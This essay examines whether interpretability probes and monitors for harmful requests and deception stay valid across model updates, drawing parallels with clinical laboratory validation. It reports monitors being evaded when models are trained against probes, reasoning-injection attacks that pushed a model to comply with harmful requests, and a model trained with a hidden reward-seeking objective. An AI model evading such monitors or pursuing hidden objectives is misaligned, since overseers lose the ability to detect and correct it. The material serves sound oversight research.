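For Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the base model and in the chat model, and only five were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list left it at about 70%. Prompt format may explain some of this, because the base model has no chat template and they had to read its features at a different token. Still, a good reconstruction score on a new version is weak evidence that the old labels apply.

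Post-training can also change how a model uses information that it continues to represent. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers in six open models before and after post-training. Probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every model at telling whether statements with and without negation were true, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected their answers. Post-training made answers worse on average when models had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although probes could separate the two classes well.

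Laubrock also swapped internal states between versions of some models. From the middle layers onward, the change was mainly at the positions after the text, where the model computes its answer. Whether the target has changed therefore depends on the tool's purpose. After an update, a probe may still detect false statements but no longer predict what the model will output.

The evidence on circuits is mixed too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a study of how models track which object has which attribute. In that study, the same components did the tracking before and after fine-tuning, but more strongly after. Another study found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the post-training method, and that some methods create a distinct mechanism.

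### Probes that keep their ranking and lose their threshold

Tsatsos tested whether probes for harmful requests could be reused on later versions of a model. The probes were built from four base models and 450 prompts, including harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the chat version and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

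The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If rotation were all that mattered, a turn of 30° would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes. The change in AUC may have been small because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

The threshold transferred less well. At the same threshold, the probes falsely flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful in the base models, and 38 to 68% in the reasoning models. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when they all shift together.

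Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found far more damage. Duan froze four kinds of probe on two models, then put the models through up to twelve updates. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, was mostly harmless. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases for each type of quantisation, but in 43 to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the type of fine-tuning.

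The choice of target probably explains much of the disagreement. Across all updates, Duan's probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for the refusal probes, which Duan had trained on the same collection of prompts that Tsatsos used. Duan also tested every probe at six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos selected the layer that worked best on the training prompts.

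Small changes in AUC hid larger losses at strict thresholds. For harmfulness probes, the median fall in AUC was 0.024, but the median fall in the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate was 10 percentage points. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the activations, which needed no new labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed repair in a targeted test. In most of these cases, then, the target was still present in the activations, but the probe no longer fit them.

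If a larger model has longer activations, the old probe cannot be applied to it. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by recording each activation's angles to the activations of several hundred fixed example texts, which gives a list of the same length in every model. Probes trained on these lists kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance performance when moved between models of 3 to 12 billion parameters.

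Results vary widely around the average. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, AUC barely changed (0.962 to 0.959). On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, leaving only 58% of the above-chance performance. Bakker and Louizos also report that transfer can fail even when a probe trained on the new model works well, so a failed transfer does not prove that the target is missing from the new model.

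How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early pretraining checkpoints to predict how later ones would perform. One design kept an AUC of about 0.75 to the end of pretraining, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

### Matrix effects in activations

Reblitz-Richardson's six instrument failures show how a tool can go wrong even when its target has not changed. They come from one research programme, which used OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to study how models decide to refuse requests.

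The threefold overshoot occurred in an attribution, a calculation that splits a total effect among a model's components. Reblitz-Richardson added up each component's contribution along OLMo-3's refusal direction and divided the sum by the amount that had actually accumulated there. The ratio should have been 1 but was 3.05, because the calculation left out a rescaling step. OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the running total (reordered normalisation), while Llama and Qwen rescale the input instead. Including this step brought the ratio to 0.9999.

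The error also distorted the shares, so dividing every contribution by three would not have fixed the problem. The feed-forward layers' share rose from 23% to 38% after the correction. The original quality check missed the error because it rejected only ratios below 0.90. The new one also rejects ratios above 1.10.

The baseline for comparison also failed. To judge whether two directions are unusually similar, researchers compare their cosine with the cosines of random directions that vary in the same pattern as real activations. The 95th percentile of the random cosines was 0.26 on OLMo-3 but 0.90 on Llama and 0.995 on Qwen, so on Qwen even two nearly identical directions would not have counted as unusually similar.

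The cause was a single entry in the activations. It carried 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama, so nearly all the random directions lined up with it. A glucose analyser would have a similar problem if a contaminant absorbed almost all the light in every sample, including the blanks. The main remedy is to rescale every entry to the same spread. Such interference also depends on where the tool reads. Reblitz-Richardson had worried that Llama's dominant entry would contaminate readings at the token where the model decides whether to refuse, but it affected only readings from the text of the request.

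At that deciding token, a positive control failed on OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions such as the one for refusal lay inside a "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space built from directions that respond to moral content. The test used the projection fraction, which is 1 for a direction entirely inside the subspace and 0 for one perpendicular to it. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out each moral direction in turn and measured it against the others. These directions should have had high values, but they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random baseline of 0.557 (again a 95th percentile). A low value for the refusal direction was therefore not evidence that it lay outside the subspace, since moral directions had low values too.

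The failure happened because activations vary in so few ways at that token. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions they effectively use:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the activations' principal directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one direction dominates, it approaches 1. At the deciding token in OLMo-3 it was 14.7, compared with 40 or more in the text of the request. In 14.7 dimensions, a typical random direction has a projection fraction of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 on a three-dimensional subspace, which is within the positive control's range.

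The two remaining failures are more like sampling errors than matrix effects. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into GPT-OSS's reasoning. Incriminating arguments made it refuse harmless requests in all seven cases, while excusing arguments made it comply with harmful requests in none of seven. Its refusals therefore looked irreversible, but the harmful requests were ones it refused very firmly, and stronger arguments later succeeded in 6 of 10 cases.

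In the other failure, Llama and OLMo-3 differed by 1.03 at layer 16 on a measure of how one-sided their refusal decisions were. Llama's decision had already formed by that layer. At layer 12, before the decision had formed in either model, the difference was 0.26. The same layer number can correspond to different stages of processing in different models, so comparing the two at layer 16 was like comparing one patient's fasting glucose with another's after lunch.

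Reblitz-Richardson notes that the list contains only the failures somebody caught. Another error made it into a published abstract. Late layers had seemed 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but the ratio fell to about 2 after a correction for the scale of the activations. A developer who moves a tool to a model with larger activations could easily make the same mistake.

### How laboratories handle a change

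ICH calls for partial validation after changes such as a move to another laboratory, new storage conditions, or a switch from plasma to serum or from rat to mouse plasma. The laboratory needs to repeat only the relevant checks, but the results must meet the criteria of a full validation.

The list also includes new lots of critical reagents, such as the antibodies in an immunoassay. One way to check a new lot is to measure the same samples with the old and new lots and compare the results. Patient samples are safer for this than manufactured controls, which may not be commutable.

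ICH requires cross-validation when someone plans to combine results from different methods or laboratories, but generally not otherwise. Each method or laboratory measures the same control samples, at three concentrations and at least three times each, along with at least 30 study samples that cover the concentration range. Plotting the difference between each sample's two results against their average can then reveal bias. By this standard, a developer needs cross-validation to plot a deception score across successive model versions, but not to audit each version separately.

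An AI developer who changes a model hopes to keep using the same interpretability method on it. The closest precedent in ICH's list is therefore the switch from rat to mouse plasma, where a laboratory uses a familiar assay on an unfamiliar kind of sample. A change of reagents is a weaker parallel because it changes the method and leaves the patients' blood the same.

### Revalidating a probe on a new model version

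A developer could prepare for updates by keeping a fixed bank of texts, with labelled positive and negative cases and several hundred ordinary transcripts, and using it for partial validation when a new version arrives.

1. Run the bank through both versions and record the activations where the probe reads them.
2. Check the surroundings. Compare the scale of the activations, look for entries that dominate the variance, and confirm that a positive control still does better than random directions.
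3. Apply the old probe unchanged, and record its AUC and its false-alarm rate at the old threshold.
4. Train a fresh probe on the new version and compare the two on texts that neither has seen.
5. If the purpose depends on how the model uses the information, repeat the steering or behavioural tests as well.

| Old probe on the new version | Fresh probe | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
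| Ranks cases well, same false-alarm rate | Ranks cases well | Little has changed | Keep the probe and threshold |
| Ranks cases well, different false-alarm rate | Ranks cases well | The scores have shifted | Set a new threshold |
| Ranks cases badly | Ranks cases well | The information is in a different direction or on a different scale | Realign or retrain, then validate the result |
| Ranks cases badly | Ranks cases badly | The target has changed, or a linear probe can no longer read it | Stop using the probe and re-examine the target |

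Labels that describe a text, such as whether a request is harmful, remain correct for every version of the model, but researchers have to collect new labels for each version's behaviour, such as whether its answer was right.

A threshold that no longer fits a probe's scores is the easiest of these problems to overlook. Suppose the probe's scores on harmless transcripts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1% of them. If a model update raises these scores by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of harmless transcripts exceed it. A developer who screens 100,000 harmless transcripts would then get about 3,400 false alarms instead of about 1,000.

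The table below adds harmful cases, with a mean of 3 and the same spread, and assumes that the update shifts all scores equally.

| Shift in all scores | False alarms | Harmful cases caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

The downward shift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Reviewers see fewer false alarms and the AUC is unchanged, but the probe misses 43% of harmful cases instead of 25%.

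Detecting such a shift takes little data. With 400 harmless texts, the standard error of the average score is 0.05, so a change of 0.5 would be obvious. Setting a new threshold takes more data because it depends on rare high scores. Of 1,000 harmless texts, only about ten should exceed a 1% threshold.

Anthropic used a threshold of this kind to monitor Mythos Preview during post-training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak strength was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. If the model's activations drift after calibration, the same cutoff may flag many more or many fewer transcripts. In Anthropic's monitoring, false alarms did limited harm because a further pipeline filtered the flagged transcripts before people read the most concerning groups.

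### When a version's lifetime is too short

Revalidating a probe with text-based labels mostly takes computing time, so a developer could do it for every version. Duan's results suggest a quick check after quantisation and a full comparison after fine-tuning. Duan also trained predictors that estimate, before an update, which probes are likely to degrade, so a developer with many probes could revalidate those first.

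Some decisions leave little time for validation, however. Anthropic allowed 24 hours for an alignment review before it gave staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out. The laboratory protocol for yes-or-no tests takes 10 to 20 days, which would fit into those six weeks, or into the ten weeks between versions 5.1 and 5.2, but not into the 24 hours. A follow-up after six months, like the one for TSH, would come after the version had been replaced.

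Probes have no day-to-day variation to measure, so they may need less time than that. In interpretability, the time goes into producing the tools and the known cases. Developers would have to retrain planted-behaviour models for each new version, and verbalisers too unless they can show that an old one still works. Anthropic trained its verbaliser from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and ran its analyses on various early versions. It warns that the behaviours it illustrates may not fully represent the final model.

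If revalidation results would arrive after the decision they were meant to inform, the developer can delay the decision or rely on a tool that is quicker to check. Using the previous version's error rates without checking them means assuming that nothing relevant has changed, and Duan's fine-tuning results show how often that assumption fails.

Validation requires a fixed version of the model to test. AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. If a model kept learning from its users, a single validation would soon be out of date, and the developer would have to keep testing cases with known answers throughout deployment, as laboratories do for quality control.

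Developers can also change the target by training a model against the tool's readings. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a frozen probe shifted the model's representations until the probe no longer detected harmful text. When the researchers kept updating the probe, its direction turned by as much as about 90°, although a linear probe could still read the harmful signal. The LessWrong post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training against a language-model monitor can sometimes degrade a separate deception probe that was not used in the training. Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, but it sometimes fixed training problems that the features had revealed, which may put weaker pressure of the same kind on the model.

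## Tools adjusted by the people who evaluate them

According to the third premise, error figures for interpretability tools do not describe a fixed method, because the people who test the tools also adjust them, often while looking at the results.

### Choices made after seeing the results

| Choice | A change that a disappointing result might prompt |
|---|---|
| Layer | Read the activations two layers later, where the classes separate better |
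| Dictionary size | Train a larger sparse autoencoder, in the hope that one feature will match the concept |
| Prompts | Reword the instruction to deceive, or drop examples that now look ambiguous |
| Threshold | Move the cutoff until the false alarms on the test cases disappear |
| Metric | Report the AUC instead of the share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Features shown | Print the ten features with the clearest labels |

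Any of these changes may be reasonable. But a test score depends on luck as well as quality, so a researcher who keeps the highest-scoring version of a tool tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck.

Suppose a researcher tries twenty settings of a probe, all with a true accuracy of 0.70. Each test uses about 230 cases, which gives a standard error of 0.03, and the errors are independent. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best score will therefore be about

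0.70 + 1.87 × 0.03 = 0.756.

Anyone who sees only this score will think the probe is right 76% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval does little to prevent this mistake, because it assumes that the researcher tried only one setting. When it is computed for the best of twenty settings, it misses the true value about 40% of the time instead of 5%. The winning setting would average 70% again on 230 new cases.

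In real searches, researchers normally test all their settings on the same cases, so the errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the best score to about 0.74. When some settings really are better than others, the search finds an improvement but overstates it. But twenty settings is a small search. With 2,000, the number of probes Natarajan and colleagues trained, the same calculation gives about 0.80. They picked the best probe for each kind of deception with hindsight, so some of their gain may be luck.

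The figure also applies to only one setting on one model. For the next model, the researcher will search again and may choose a different layer and prompt, whose error nobody has measured. A developer can avoid this by treating the search as part of the method. For example, the written procedure might be to train a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on the training prompts. That procedure stays the same even when the chosen layer changes, so the developer can validate it by running the whole search on several models and scoring each selected probe on new cases.

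The choice of analysis method can change the finding as well as its score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for the circuit that a small Llama model uses to name a year later than the one in the prompt. They varied how they estimated and combined the effects of the model's internal connections, while keeping the model and data the same. One configuration returned a circuit of 28 connections and another returned 10. The two circuits matched the full model about equally well, giving a different answer from it on 19% and 20% of inputs. But their overlap was only 0.086, which works out to 3 of the 35 distinct connections in the two circuits.

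*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation, so low overlap between circuits can exaggerate the disagreement. That would reassure an auditor who wants to know what the model computes, but it would not help one who needs to know which components to monitor or remove.

### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Statisticians use the term "double dipping" for choosing a hypothesis and testing it on the same data. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, dates concerns about the practice to the 1940s and describes it as still common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

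Interpretability researchers often adjust the circuits they evaluate. A search measures the effect of each connection on a set of prompts and keeps those with the largest effects. These effects vary widely between prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean, and often exceeded the mean when they used a common fast approximation. Some connections therefore enter the circuit because they happened to matter on those prompts. If the researcher then uses the same prompts to test how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, these connections raise its score.

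Mechanistic Validity, a website that proposes standards for interpretability claims, calls this overlap the most common reliability failure in current practice. Researchers can avoid it by setting some prompts aside before the search begins. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes such data splitting as the oldest and simplest solution, but notes that each half has less statistical power. If the researcher with 230 cases used half for choosing and half for testing, the standard error in each half would rise from 0.03 to about 0.042.

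Testing on separate prompts does not protect against a poor metric, however. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran circuit-search methods on one set of prompts, scored the resulting circuits on 100 others, and used a further 100 to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They then compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. On four tasks, the circuit with the better standard score matched the full model less often on the final prompts in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

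The score also depends on what replaces the signals from outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues made altered versions of a known circuit for the later-year task and compared them in the same way. The worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when they substituted signals from another prompt, and in 53.4% when they substituted zeros. Part of this difference may arise because the final test they used to judge which circuit was worse also substituted signals from other prompts.

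### Tools that succeed on untrained networks

Some tools are flexible enough to produce a good score regardless of what the network has learned. The clearest case is in causal abstraction, where researchers explain a network by showing that it carries out a simple algorithm.

If a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, a language model should continue with "Juana". One algorithm for this stores one fact, whether the giver was named first or second, and answers with the other name. To test whether a model stores the same fact, a researcher runs the model on two sentences, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the fact from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

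The researcher first has to locate the fact by training an alignment map, a function that rearranges the activation so that the fact sits in known positions. Most earlier work used linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) also tried nonlinear maps and reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They reached more than 80% on a small untrained network with a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal. When the map is this powerful, the score mostly reflects what the map has learned.

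Sutter and colleagues also prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task and meets certain technical conditions. Their experiments go beyond the proof because they include untrained networks, which do not solve the task.

Testing on new sentences did not expose the problem either. The maps still scored 100%, and failed only when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in training. Held-out prompts are therefore a weak check if they use the same template and the same short list of names as the training prompts. Linear maps were better, because they came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. But they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they may have learned some of the task too.

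**Random and untrained baselines.** An obvious precaution is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The 2025 paper collects similar false findings from probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits in random networks. For example, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders often scored similarly on trained and random models, both for reconstruction and for the quality of their labels.

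Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead of the model. They fixed parts of a sparse autoencoder at random values, or let its feature directions move only slightly from a random start, and trained the rest as usual. These versions scored close to fully trained ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90), detecting known concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

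The directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, which is more than "slightly" suggests and leaves room for some learning. Even so, each would still count as the same feature as its starting point under the 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features.

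Mechanistic Validity recommends reporting three numbers and gives an invented example. In it, a procedure has an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48, which compares well with published results, and scores 0.38 with random directions and 0.33 on the untrained model. The findings are therefore the margins of 0.10 over random directions and 0.15 over the untrained model.

Such baselines subtract what a flexible tool or the network's architecture can achieve without training. They do not remove the inflation that comes from picking the best-scoring setting unless the researcher repeats the selection on the untrained network. In the example with twenty settings, suppose the true accuracy on an untrained network is also 0.70. If the researcher runs only the winning setting on that network, the expected score is 0.70, and the gap of 0.056 looks like something the model learned. Trying all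 twenty settings on the untrained network and taking the best score removes the expected gap.

A baseline also cannot show that a tool measures the intended property. A deception probe that really detects role-play could score near chance on an untrained network and well on a trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with random networks a low bar and recommends further controls, such as shuffled labels and partly trained checkpoints. Many of these controls take little compute. Twenty random repeats can give a p-value just under 0.05, because the smallest possible value is 1/21.

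### Laboratories that modify their own tests

Laboratories also evaluate tests that they have adjusted themselves. The College of American Pathologists (CAP, 2015) defines a laboratory-developed test as one that is performed by the laboratory that developed it and that the FDA has not cleared or approved. Hospitals use such tests in patient care, and their staff may build them partly from reagents sold only for research.

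The main US requirements are in 42 CFR 493.1253. A laboratory that introduces an FDA-cleared test without modifying it must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and range of reportable results. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients.

A laboratory that modifies the test, or develops its own, must establish all these figures itself before it reports any patient's result. Before then, it must also find the smallest amount the test can detect, identify the substances that interfere with it, and measure anything else that the test's performance requires.

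The people who adjust a clinical test also produce its error figures, much as in interpretability, and this section of the rules sets no numerical limits for those figures. However, the law requires them to measure performance again after a modification, whereas a researcher who moves a probe to another layer has no such obligation.

The FDA tried to bring in outside review. In May 2024 it issued a rule that counted laboratories as manufacturers, which would have put their tests under its medical device regulations. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, and the agency restored the old wording on 19 September. *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from AABB, a blood-banking association that had opposed the rule, reports that the court found the FDA had exceeded its authority and that the agency did not appeal. According to CLP, a trade magazine, the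 FDA has returned to its earlier policy of enforcement discretion, which in practice leaves most of these tests outside device regulation.

FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates that the reversal saves about $1.4 billion a year and gives up benefits worth about $3.7 billion. This suggests a net loss, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

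Laboratory-developed tests are still subject to checks that interpretability tools lack. Laboratories need federal certification, and inspectors visit them. Outside bodies also send them blind samples, which may reveal that a laboratory has tuned its test to its own specimens. AMP (2026) cites a decade of these blind-sample surveys as evidence of excellent performance in molecular testing. AMP is an association whose members develop and run many laboratory-developed tests, so it has an interest in the matter, but outsiders can at least examine the surveys.

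Laboratories also have to follow a written procedure. The director must approve, sign and date every change before anyone uses it, and the laboratory must keep a copy of each version with the dates it came into and went out of use. If someone later questions a result, the laboratory can find out which version produced it.

Under the regulations, a laboratory may use calibration material as a control sample only if it comes from a different lot than the one used to calibrate the test or set its cutoff. This precaution keeps the laboratory from checking a test with the same material it used to adjust it. A probe researcher follows the same principle by setting the threshold on one group of transcripts and counting false alarms on another.

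These requirements could weaken. The agency that administers them asked for public comments by 14 September 2026, and Sundling (2026) wrote in a pathologist's newsletter, *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, that a proposal to deregulate was expected to follow.

### Attempts to fix the method in advance

Interpretability researchers could adopt a written procedure without waiting for a regulator. A few already preregister their studies, recording the hypotheses, the analysis and the criteria for success before seeing the data. Preregistration is not yet the norm, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues did not require it. *Position* audited ten interpretability papers and found that three had a partial sensitivity analysis and none had a test that could have falsified the main claim. The ten papers were hand-picked, so the audit cannot show how common the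 problem is.

Preregistration makes unwelcome results harder to explain away. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma. The study preregistered its hypotheses, analysis and smallest effect of interest, and the result went in the direction opposite to the prediction. If the author had been free to change the analysis, they might have found one that agreed with the prediction.

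*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the instrument or the intervention failed its own validity check, and the study never converts these cases into passes or failures, much as a laboratory rejects a run when the controls fail. The study also set aside three unevaluated models, trained from new random seeds, for a later replication.

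Numerical targets help for a similar reason. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a researcher who misses a target set in advance cannot quietly replace the claim with a weaker one. It credits three of its most useful results to missed targets.

Critics of preregistration point out that when an AI experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, a researcher can try many versions privately and register the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because an expensive experiment at least discourages people from trying dozens of versions. That is a good argument for having a rule, but researchers can still break the rule, so test cases they have never had access to are better protection.

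In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind auditing game. They trained a language model to have the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when this made its answers worse. (Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training.) Four teams then looked for anything concerning in the model, without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

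Blinding solves much of the problem of adjustable tools without requiring teams to freeze them. A team that does not know the answer cannot adjust its layer, prompts and features towards it, however often it changes them.

The game is less informative about any particular tool. The teams combined several methods, so the three successes do not give a success rate for sparse autoencoders, and the fourth team's failure may reflect its limited access. All four teams also investigated the same model, which had a hidden objective, so the game cannot show how often a team would report one in a model that has none. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for shared test models and for tasks with known answers that are not cherry-picked. Researchers could use these to repeat such trials.

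### Developing first and testing afterwards

Settling everything in advance could be a mistake in a field that still learns largely by trial and error. Reblitz-Richardson added the missing rescaling step to the attribution calculation only after seeing an impossible ratio of 3.05. The change was correct, and a researcher who had to keep the original calculation would have gone on publishing wrong numbers.

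The statistician John Tukey distinguished exploratory analysis, which generates hypotheses, from confirmatory analysis, which tests them on independent data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements. Researchers can do both if they do them at different times. A team could adjust a probe freely for two months, then write down the layer, prompts, threshold and metric, and run that version once on cases the team has not used before. If the probe fails, the team can go back to adjusting it, just as laboratories can return to an earlier stage of validation after finding a fault.

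The adjustments then don't invalidate the error figures, which apply only to the frozen version. Reblitz-Richardson's corrected calculation would be a new version with its own test.

Each new version needs new test cases, though. A team that tests twenty successive versions on the same 230 held-out cases and releases the best is again choosing the highest of twenty scores. The team can easily replace the harmless cases with other ordinary transcripts, but confirmed cases of deception are scarce. A team with only a few dozen may have to choose between using them to improve the probe and keeping them to test it.

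## Error rates when a tool has been used only a few times

Confirmed cases of deception are scarce partly because the tools for finding them are new. The fourth premise is that developers also use each tool too few times to work out how often it is wrong. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a use and whether anyone later learns if the tool's reading was right.

### What laboratories gain from repetition

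A laboratory that measures the same control sample every day can plot the results on a control chart, with a line at the average of earlier results and limits on either side, usually at two and three standard deviations. If nothing has changed, about one result in 22 falls outside the two-standard-deviation limits and one in 370 outside the three-standard-deviation limits. *A retrospective analysis of MS/MS screening for IEM in high-risk areas* (He, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese hospital laboratory that screens newborns for inherited metabolic diseases. It treats a control result beyond two standard deviations as a warning. If a result is beyond three, staff must correct the fault before they test any more samples.

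Wang, Summerhill and colleagues (2013), in *Development and validation of a robust automated analysis*, report an unusually long series of control measurements. They measured fatty acids in blood plasma for a large diabetes study and included the same pooled human plasma in every batch as a control. They set limits for the control from 60 batches and ran it in 860 batches over 20 months. No batch fell outside the limits for two omega-3 fatty acids, DHA and EPA, whose long-term coefficients of variation were 2.8% and 6.8%.

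That record may be slightly too good. If the limits were set at the usual three standard deviations, about two of the 860 results for each fatty acid should have fallen outside them by chance, and there was only a 10% chance of seeing none. The limits were probably a little wide. The long series also revealed weaknesses that might not have shown up in a few good batches, such as a coefficient of variation of 38% for one fatty acid that made up about 0.25% of the total.

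Laboratories usually collect about 20 control results before they set limits, because a standard deviation calculated from fewer results is unreliable. The table gives the 95% range for the true standard deviation when the estimate is 1, assuming normally distributed results.

| Control results | Range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 |
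| 60 | 0.85 to 1.22 |

Using twenty control measurements to estimate the standard deviation is a compromise. If the true standard deviation is 1.46 times the estimate, limits that the laboratory meant to set at three standard deviations are really at about two, and 4% of good runs will set off an alarm instead of 0.3%.

The laboratory that He and colleagues describe uses the Grubbs test until it has 20 results. The test checks whether the most extreme result is too far from the others for so small a set. The ordinary limit of three standard deviations from the mean would fail here because an outlier inflates the standard deviation of any set that includes it. In a set of n results, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. That maximum is 1.15 for three results and 2.85 for ten, so no result, however extreme, could exceed the limit until there were eleven.

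Laboratories therefore start with provisional figures and replace them later. *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty* (Ćelap, Vukasović and colleagues, 2017) gives a Croatian working group's recommendations. The laboratory first measures control samples three times a day for five days. After about six months of routine use, it estimates the uncertainty again from its accumulated control results. The second estimate should cover changes of reagents, calibrators and staff, which fifteen measurements in one week would mostly miss.

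### How much a short record can prove

Auditors who use a tool ten times without a known error may be tempted to call it reliable. If the tool is wrong in a fraction p of cases, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
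|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a tool makes no errors in ten trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 26%. The trials can't rule out a rate that high, though they don't make it likely. A tool that is wrong a quarter of the time would make no errors in ten trials about 6% of the time. For more than about 30 error-free trials, 3/n approximates the bound well, where n is the number of trials.

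The laboratory protocol for yes-or-no tests uses 50 positive and 50 negative specimens. If the test makes no mistakes, the upper bounds on the rates of missed cases and false alarms are both 5.8%. A single error among the 50 specimens of either kind raises the corresponding bound to 9.1%. These bounds may be fine for a probe that helps reviewers decide what to read first, but they are much less reassuring if a negative result will help to clear a model for release.

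### What counts as one use

The fourth premise looks plainly true if we count audits, because a new model is audited once, but plainly false if we count messages, because a probe can score millions of them in a day.

The formula for the bound requires independent trials, and turns in the same conversation are rarely independent. If a probe mistakes a piece of fiction for deception on one turn, it will probably do so on the next. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

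n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the number of turns, m is the number of turns in each conversation and r is the correlation between the probe's errors on turns in the same conversation. With 2,000 turns in 100 conversations of 20, and a correlation of 0.5, the sample is worth

2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 190

independent turns. If the probe made no errors at all, the bound on its error rate would be about 1.6%, not the 0.15% that 2,000 independent turns would give. With a correlation of 1 the sample would be worth only 100 turns, one for each conversation.

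All 190 still come from one model. A probe might give false alarms on 1% of messages in half of all models and on 20% in the other half. A million messages from one model would give a very precise estimate of one of these rates but no information about the other. The developer needs results from many models to estimate how the probe will do on the next one, and six models without a failure would leave an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate.

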